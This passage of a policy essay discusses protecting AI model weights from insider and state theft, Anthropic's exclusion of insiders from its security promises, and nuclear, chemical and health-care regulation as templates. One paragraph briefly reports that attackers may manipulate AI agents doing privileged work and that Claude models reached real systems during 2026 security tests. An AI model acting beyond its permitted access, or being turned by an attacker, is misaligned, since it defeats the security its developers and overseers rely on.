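A narrower promise has some merit if the company can keep it. Stopping a skilled engineer who maintains the servers is far harder than stopping an outsider, and a promise to stop one might be false. The security blogger praised Anthropic for stating the limit openly. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data still obstruct employees, but Anthropic does not claim these controls are sufficient against the best-placed insiders.

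But the insiders it excludes are among the most likely thieves. Snowden and Ding both had legitimate access. A state that can't break in can recruit or threaten someone who works there, so a defence against states is incomplete if it leaves out insiders. AI agents add to the risk, because they do more and more of a company's privileged work and an attacker may be able to manipulate them. After Claude models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security".

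Anthropic's own policy treats the exclusion as temporary. The policy recommends controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate research. Vetting staff and dividing up access take a long time, so a company that expects to reach that point soon should start now. In the meantime, it could give a red team a real server engineer's account and publish how much of a dummy model the team copied before anyone stopped it.

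### Who should enforce the standards

The developers largely set their own security standards and decide whether they have met them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that, according to Rosen, better security would involve isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. These measures could slow development, but if every company had to adopt them, careful companies would at least not fall behind others in the same country.

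Anthropic also says it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this under voluntary arrangements until governments do. But a developer can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive.

RAND has studied the regulation of nuclear, chemical and health-care security as possible templates for protecting model weights. The American rules for nuclear power stations come closest to what is needed. The regulator defines the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including insiders, and stages mock assaults at each plant about every three years, so a plant can't choose an easier enemy to be tested against. But the rules make the government, rather than the plant's owner, responsible for defending against attacks by a foreign state. An AI company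 can't stop a top-priority state operation alone either. Rosen wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help, and it would be sensible to make that support a condition of holding them to SL4 or SL5.

The American programme for chemical plants sorted high-risk sites into tiers and approved a security plan for each. This site-by-site approach would suit AI companies, whose buildings and suppliers differ widely. But Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023, and companies will hesitate to spend years on a secure data centre if the rule requiring it may lapse.

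Health-care regulators give organisations much more freedom to choose their own safeguards, and often investigate only after a complaint or a reported breach. This can work for patient records, because the threat of a fine encourages thousands of hospitals and insurers to take reasonable care. It works badly for model weights, because the victim may never notice the theft and a fine would not get the weights back.

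Inspections like those at nuclear plants are more practical for AI than they might sound, since only a few companies hold weights that a leading state would prioritise stealing. Finding inspectors is harder, because they would need to be as skilled as a state's hackers and would learn exactly where each company's defences are weakest. Their reports would also be valuable to a thief, so the regulator would have to protect them as carefully as the companies protect the weights.
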